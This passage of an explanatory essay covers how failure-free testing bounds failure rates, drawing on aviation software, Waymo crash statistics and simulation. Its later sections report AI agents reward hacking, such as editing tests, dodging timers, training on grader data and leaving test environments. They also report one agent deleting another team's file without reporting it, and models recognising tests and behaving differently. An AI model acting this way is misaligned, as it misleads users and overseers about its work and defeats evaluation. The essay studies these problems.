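$$p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which gives $3/n$ as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For the robot, that bound is one injury in about 2,400 trips. A hospital that wanted a bound of one injury per million trips would need three million trips without an injury, which would take one robot about 400 years, or 400 robots about one year.

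The rule works equally well for hours, miles or the number of times an emergency system has to act. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. The rule also assumes that future use will resemble past use and that somebody notices every failure. If a visitor is bruised and doesn't report it, the record will show too few failures.

### One failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted target in the field, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in a civil airliner. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one aircraft, or about 340 years for a fleet of a thousand.

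The target is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to have many other critical systems.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

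Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could reach the target faster by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, six fixes brought the chance of failure per input below 0.1%. If the trend continued, testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years (this matches the earlier figure by coincidence).

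Bug fixing slows down because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. In tests of a military-style command and control system, engineers at first had to test for 22 times as long as the average time between failures they could claim. By the 130th failure, they had to test for 70 times as long.

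Aircraft fly anyway, and have a good safety record. The requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote excluded software faults from the required figure, and certifiers relied instead on how carefully the developers worked. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) summed up the official position as an admission that, since nobody could prove the required figure, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini also stressed that they had never set one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

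Calculation can't simply replace the missing hours of operation, because it may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, complains that expensive analyses supporting very low accident rates are "so often wrong". Suppose an analysis puts the failure rate at one in a billion hours, but there is one chance in 100 that it contains a mistake and the true rate is one in a million. The overall risk is then at least one in 100 million per hour, ten times the target, and it would be even if the analysis had given a lower rate.

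### How far would a car have to drive?

Car crashes are much more common than catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, so it takes less operating experience to show that driverless cars are safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

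Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If $H$ is the human death rate and the cars' true rate is lower by a fraction $A$, Kalra and Paddock's formula simplifies to

$$n=\frac{(1-A)\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{A^2H}$$

The constant 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because $A$ is squared in the denominator, small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. A 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, while a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

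| What the miles would have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. Their calculation still holds, but robotaxi companies have since released their cars first and then collected the miles with passengers on board. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless vehicles were on the road.

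### Waymo's injury record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is well over the 161 million miles in the injury column above, and the measured improvement is far more than 20%. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82.12%. Dividing 841 by 0.8212 gives about 1,024 expected crashes, so the cars must have had about 183.

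Chance alone can't explain this gap. A count of 183 random events typically varies by about its square root, which here is 13.5. Twice that in either direction gives a range of 156 to 210 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 80% and 85%.

The choice of human benchmark affects the result much more than sampling error does. Waymo starts from police records, assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers falls to about 700 and the reduction to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city.

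Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is fair in principle, because a robotaxi in a crowded centre faces more risks than a commuter in a quiet suburb. But the available mileage data don't allow a similar correction for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

The average human driver isn't a very demanding standard either, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would crash less often, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Vehicle age matters less. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that its vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

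Robotaxis have another advantage in the injury figures because they often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag inflating in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, but it does not show exactly how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

### The insurers' study

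The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The comparison had to deal with a large difference in reporting, because from 2021 federal rules required companies to report almost any contact involving an automated car, including scrapes that a human driver would ignore.

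The researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then dropped those on private property, those under manual control, those that were not really crashes, and two with no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

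By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Neither rate includes freeways.

The judgements were subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. But Teoh and colleagues generally chose the option less favourable to Waymo, such as counting every "maybe" as a crash. They may have counted more crashes than police would have heard about, because the reports mentioned police involvement in only 68% of the cases marked "yes".

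The table shows both analyses, with all rates per million miles. Waymo's columns cover crashes with injuries up to June 2026, and the institute's cover all police-reportable crashes up to the end of 2024.

| City | Injury crashes: Waymo cars | Injury crashes: human drivers, by Waymo's estimate | Reportable crashes: Waymo cars | Reportable crashes: human drivers, by IIHS's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
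| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | not covered | not covered |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

In the institute's data, Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate. That figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the early result was probably due to chance.

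San Francisco is a harder case because the sources disagree about how often human drivers have injury crashes. Waymo puts the rate there at 6.71 crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, less than a fifth as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since Teoh and colleagues' area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets its cars use.

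Across all cities, the two analyses agree almost exactly on injuries, with reductions of 82% and 81%. But both Waymo's rate and the human rate are more than twice as high in the company's analysis, so the agreement is weaker than those percentages suggest. A more informative comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo. It sets the company's own count of its injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) against the institute's uncorrected human rate (1.49), and still gives a reduction of 55%. It is hard to find a reasonable comparison in which Waymo's cars injure people as often as human drivers do.

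The result applies only to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general, because only Waymo published the mileage that Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 comparable crashes, but nobody outside the company knows how far they drove. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Teoh calls the results "encouraging signs" and says the next task is to fix data collection.

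### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths. At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo car. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another car then struck him.

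The robotaxi does not seem to have caused either death. But an analyst who drops these crashes from Waymo's total must also drop the crashes that human drivers didn't cause from the human total. Showing that Waymo's robotaxis match the 2013 human rate would take about 435 million miles with one death counted and about 580 million with two.

For a closer comparison, the institute's data show that human drivers in its study areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been involved in about six. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as those drivers, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. That result is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and one more death would weaken it considerably. Waymo says that it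 has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths, and so does not report them separately.

Serious injuries provide indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected and three observed. If deaths fell in proportion to serious injuries, the cars would prevent most of them, but they may not, because a machine may fail differently from a person. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

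### What an average leaves out

By July 2026 Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The problem returned in the autumn. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported. At the end of November Carscoops reported, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had issued two new recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

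Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the November incidents. The incidents would therefore not change the injury rate, even if Waymo's safety figures covered freeways, which they don't. A car that drives past a barrier into a work zone is still in a hazardous state, because whether anyone gets hurt depends on where the road workers happen to be standing.

The same weakness had appeared with school buses in late 2025. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped buses around 20 times, including several times after the company had changed its software to prevent this. No child was hurt. Waymo also reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. A system may be much safer than people on average but much worse in one particular situation.

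The rule of three assumes that each mile is an independent trial, but robotaxis with the same software share its faults, as Cruise's did. If one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, the next will probably do the same. A million miles through the same few road closures therefore provide much less evidence than a million miles through different ones. If the fleet has never encountered a particular layout, its 271 million miles provide no direct evidence about how it would handle that layout.

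Sharing software also has an advantage, since one fix can improve every car at once, whereas human drivers have to learn each lesson separately. But the fix has to work without breaking something else.

Each software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, so a long clean record before a fix is only limited evidence of safety after it. Waymo's published rates combine all its software releases. The company says, correctly, that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a statistical test, but combining them means that no published figure is specific to the software now on the road.

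A small chance of a very bad update can dominate the risk. Suppose a release has a 99% chance of keeping the injury rate at 0.67 per million miles and a 1% chance of making it 100 times worse. The expected rate is then

$$0.99\times0.67+0.01\times67\approx1.33$$

which is twice the old rate. In practice, a company whose cars drive millions of miles a week would notice such a disaster within a day or so, and could limit the damage by sending each update to a few cars first.

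Rare harms take far longer to notice. After a new release, the fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show again that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the institute's rate for human drivers. At five million miles a week, that would take about half a year, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

The problem is worse for AI agents because developers replace the underlying model every few months, and customers keep adding tools and finding new uses. A hundred thousand successful jobs with last spring's model are useful evidence about how that model performs on those jobs, but not necessarily about a newer model or other jobs. Agent work also has no standard unit comparable to miles driven for cars.

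### Testing in simulation

Most real miles involve no danger, so they provide little evidence about how a car copes with it. Simulation can skip those miles. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the robotaxi crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. That amounts to one crash per 100 million miles, and testers on the road would need about 300 million crash-free miles to show that the rate is no higher. A simulator can start each run a second before the other car swerves, so 3,000 crash-free runs would show the same thing.

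More generally, engineers can write the crash rate as a sum over situations:

$$\text{crashes per mile}=\sum_s f_s\,c_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often situation $s$ arises per mile, and $c_s$ is the chance that the car crashes when it does. Engineers estimate $f_s$ from road data and $c_s$ from simulation. The situations they simulate come from a scenario library, which is built from recordings, crash reports and engineers' imaginations. If the library has no entry for a half-closed freeway with a patrol car across it, that situation adds nothing to the calculated rate, however dangerous it is. Scenario testing therefore has the same difficulty as hazard analysis, because somebody has to think of the situation.

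Search programs reduce this dependence on imagination. Instead of running every variation, the program changes the speeds, gaps and timing, keeps whatever brings the car closest to a crash, and tries again from there. This is a good way to find faults. By itself it gives no crash rate, because the program has picked unusually dangerous cases on purpose. Testers can correct for this by giving each simulated crash a weight:

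$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{r(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

$N$ is the number of runs, and $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The fraction divides how often the situation $x_i$ occurs on real roads, $r$, by how often the program chose it, $q$. If the program makes sudden braking 1,000 times as common as it really is, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. In 2023 a University of Michigan group led by Henry Liu trained simulated drivers to misbehave at critical moments, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

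In 1993, Butler and Finelli also saw faster testing as the only way to demonstrate their strict target. They calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system with only one input a day. This did not help them with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Modern computers can run many simulations in parallel, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. With that many, sampling error almost disappears, and the simulator's accuracy becomes the main source of doubt.

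The simulated traffic has to react to the car. If engineers just replay a recording, the other vehicles follow their original paths even when the robotaxi brakes or swerves, so the outcome soon becomes unrealistic. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users respond. Their responses have to match those of real people, because if simulated drivers always brake in time, the car's risky manoeuvres will look safe.

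The simulated sensors also have to produce misleading data about as often as real ones do. A camera facing a low sun may miss a cyclist, and if the simulator never reproduces the glare, a billion runs won't reveal the problem. An estimate of $f_s$ that is ten times too low also makes the corresponding part of the estimated crash rate ten times too low, no matter how many runs the testers add.

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to check a simulator on common kinds of crash. Engineers could simulate the same miles and see whether the result comes close to the 183 injury crashes on record. A prediction of 90 or 400 would clearly be wrong. So would one that got the total right but put most of the crashes at intersections, where Waymo counted only 15, compared with 88 between vehicles travelling one behind the other.

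No such check is possible yet for fatal crashes. Waymo has instead reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they leave out any fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

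Someone or something also has to judge whether each run went well, and people can't watch tens of billions of miles of driving. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that as computers make huge numbers of tests practical, confidence depends more on the test equipment and on the program that marks each result as a pass or a failure. Waymo gives this job to a separate AI system, which it calls the Critic, so that the driving software isn't "grading its own homework". Using a separate system helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If both learned from recordings in which nobody drove into a closed lane, the Critic may not mark it as a failure when the driving software does so.

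## Can a test be trusted when the system can exploit it?

The rule of three and the simulation formulas work only if a system behaves in the test as it will in use. This is a safe assumption for most machines. A lift's brakes, for example, work the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The famous exception is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a system that searches for its own actions can come to behave differently in tests and in use without anyone planning it.

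Suppose the maker of the hospital's planning robot tunes it in a simulated ward where patients always step aside in time. Driving straight at people is fast there and never causes a collision, so the tuning favours it. If the maker uses the same simulator for the final safety test, the robot gets a perfect score, even though its driving would injure someone on a real ward. The robot hasn't deceived anyone, because the tuning just kept whatever scored best in the simulator.

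MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a stranger example. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have more personality, so it trained the model on scores for a "nerdy" style. Answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit.

### Reward hacking

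Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what the user wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a function that counts the days between two dates. One of the project's 20 tests fails because the function returns 1 for 28 February to 1 March 2028, when the answer is 2. A proper repair would make the function account for leap years. The agent could instead change the 2 in the test file to a 1, or add a line that returns 2 for those dates only. All 20 tests would then pass, but the function would still be wrong in other leap years. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which agents can easily take either shortcut.

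*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives two examples of shortcuts that are harder to spot. In a task that rewarded faster training code, the model moved the work into a function that the timer did not cover. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

This makes it harder to measure what agents can do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some of the apparent successes on METR's longest tasks were illegitimate, because the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. The problem was especially bad with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software, and the model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those runs:

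| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. If horizons double every 131 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 20 months of progress.

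### What a cheating rate predicts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted part of a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an out-of-scope or forbidden action, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates across 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, chance alone can move a rate by about three percentage points, so the two OpenAI models may not really differ. AISI treats all its rates as minimums because it used another AI model to detect cheating, and that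 model may have missed cases.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. Across 25 scenarios and 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are imprecise; Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

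The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is wide enough to justify checking Gemini's work more closely. But Astra's cheating rate on a particular customer's jobs may differ from its 0.8% average. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests.

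Cheating rates also vary greatly between tests. Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored the same on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), used a different benchmark and found cheating rates of about 30% for Opus 5.5 and 10% for Fable 5.2. Both benchmarks may be measuring correctly, but on tasks that elicit cheating to different degrees.

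Task difficulty seems to be an important reason that systems cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones, where users are least able to check the result.

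Cheating can also change which model looks more capable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Excluding those attempts lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Cheating had inflated some models' scores up to fivefold.

Agents have also left their test environments and reached outside systems without authorisation, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its published account of how it tested the models. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

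### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually test one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data. They included 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent, and about 16,000 of these used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

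Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions banned workarounds and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

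| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

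The 94% comes from teams working live, where only 4% of agents cheated if they had seen nothing but honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a team in which nobody has cheated yet is more likely to have a problem that is hard to cheat on. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats. With no accepted cheat in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one, 96% did. The same change raised GPT-4.1's share from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

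An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that using it is allowed. The apparent permission seems to matter more. Single agents given only the sentence about acceptance cheated in 30 of 68 runs, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. An anonymous piece of working cheat code raised the number only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. But the method must matter too, because agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected.

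Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20% if it had no label.

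The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These results matter for anyone who tests a single agent and then deploys a team. If each agent alone has a 7% chance of cheating, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one in a team of 16 cheats is

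$$1-0.93^{16}\approx 0.69$$

One accepted cheat may then be enough to change what the other agents do, but the size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the Opus 5.5 result does not extend to every Claude model. All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, unlike most real jobs.

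### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The model may notice invented company names, a suspiciously convenient password or a task that no real user would send. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability grows with model size. It appears in Chinese models as well as American ones. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

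The rule of three shows how much this could matter. Take the worst case, in which a model recognises a fraction $a$ of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so after $n$ tests without a failure the 95% upper bound on its failure rate becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

Three thousand tests without a failure would normally put an upper bound of one in 1,000 uses on the failure rate. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, so in the worst case only the unrecognised tests count as evidence. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound rises to one in 100, and if it recognises them all, no number of tests is enough. Real models may do better than this, because a model can recognise a test and behave no differently.

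Researchers therefore have to measure both whether a model recognizes a test and what effect that recognition has. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models can distinguish transcripts of real use from transcripts of the evaluations in current system cards. The same data show which benchmarks are easiest to spot. Other researchers search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or use interpretability tools to look for signs of this awareness in its internal activity.

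Anthropic used the internal method for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card. An AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need this information to correct the other safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on "metagaming", or reasoning about the test instead of the task, in both evaluations and training.

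The most direct way to measure the effect is to change what the model believes. peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a single task with a very blunt hint, and peralice calls the work tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

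Models can also misjudge what a test is for. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance, but in about 70% of samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured. An attempt based on a wrong guess still distorts the result. One outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

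### Making tests harder to exploit

Hidden tests are an obvious remedy, because an agent that doesn't know which dates the grader will try can't write special answers for them. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. But METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Gabor and colleagues also found that hidden tests added very little to what an AI judge had already caught.

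Varying the tasks helps for a similar reason, since a shortcut that works in one test ward may fail in the next. Designers can also close the loopholes they know about, although a capable agent may find one before they do. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of runs to under 1%, without reducing success at the tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it also removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored.

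Telling models not to cheat works surprisingly well, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

Human review of transcripts catches much of what automatic scoring misses. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and then several people examine each one. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warned that its search tool might have missed others. But the transcript may not help much. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating action in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than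 half the time. peralice at first took several of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grader errors because the model's account of its solution sounded innocent. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the account didn't match those in the code.

Developers can make tests less recognisable by building them from real work, as Hong did at Epoch AI. OpenAI's Astra system card forecasts misbehaviour using simulated versions of the company's internal coding traffic. Like replayed traffic recordings, such tests can't react when the agent does something new. They also reflect past uses, and real jobs often have no answer key.

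Measuring behaviour after release avoids the artificial setting. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and they can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many jobs the agents did. They probably also miss the most successful hacks, because a user who sees a finished job has no reason to complain. Companies that hold the full logs could measure this much better by having people check a random sample of completed work.

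### Does the problem grow with capability?

These may well be fixable flaws in tests and training. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. One of the most capable models available had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. Fairly simple changes to tasks and instructions removed most of the cheating in the studies by Thaman and Kouremetis.

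The opposing view is that the rate of cheating is the wrong thing to watch. AISI argues that the harm could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect. Developers also give their best models the hardest work, where models seem most likely to cheat. Fable 5.2's behaviour fits this view, since it cheated less than its predecessor overall but responded more to a hint that it was in a test.

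The measured rate of cheating is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. A measured rate of 0.9% means a true rate of 1% if reviewers catch 90% of cheating, but 10% if they catch only 9%. AISI sensibly checked its monitor against examples that people had found by hand, but this can't show how well the monitor detects cheating that people miss.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. On its own, this reasoning would make any test result alarming, whether it showed a lot of misbehaviour or very little. METR's solution is to look for evidence about whether misbehaviour would be detected, which it says requires deep access to a developer's internal systems and cannot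 come from a traditional test before release.

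## What can be proved about a system's choices before it runs?

A test covers only the cases somebody runs, and a capable agent may recognise or exploit them. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought of. Formal verification, the use of such proofs on software and machines, has a good record on preprogrammed systems. For example, developers proved that the safety-critical software for Paris's driverless Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, met its specification. It is harder to prove how a system that selects its own actions will behave, because nobody has a list of those actions in advance.

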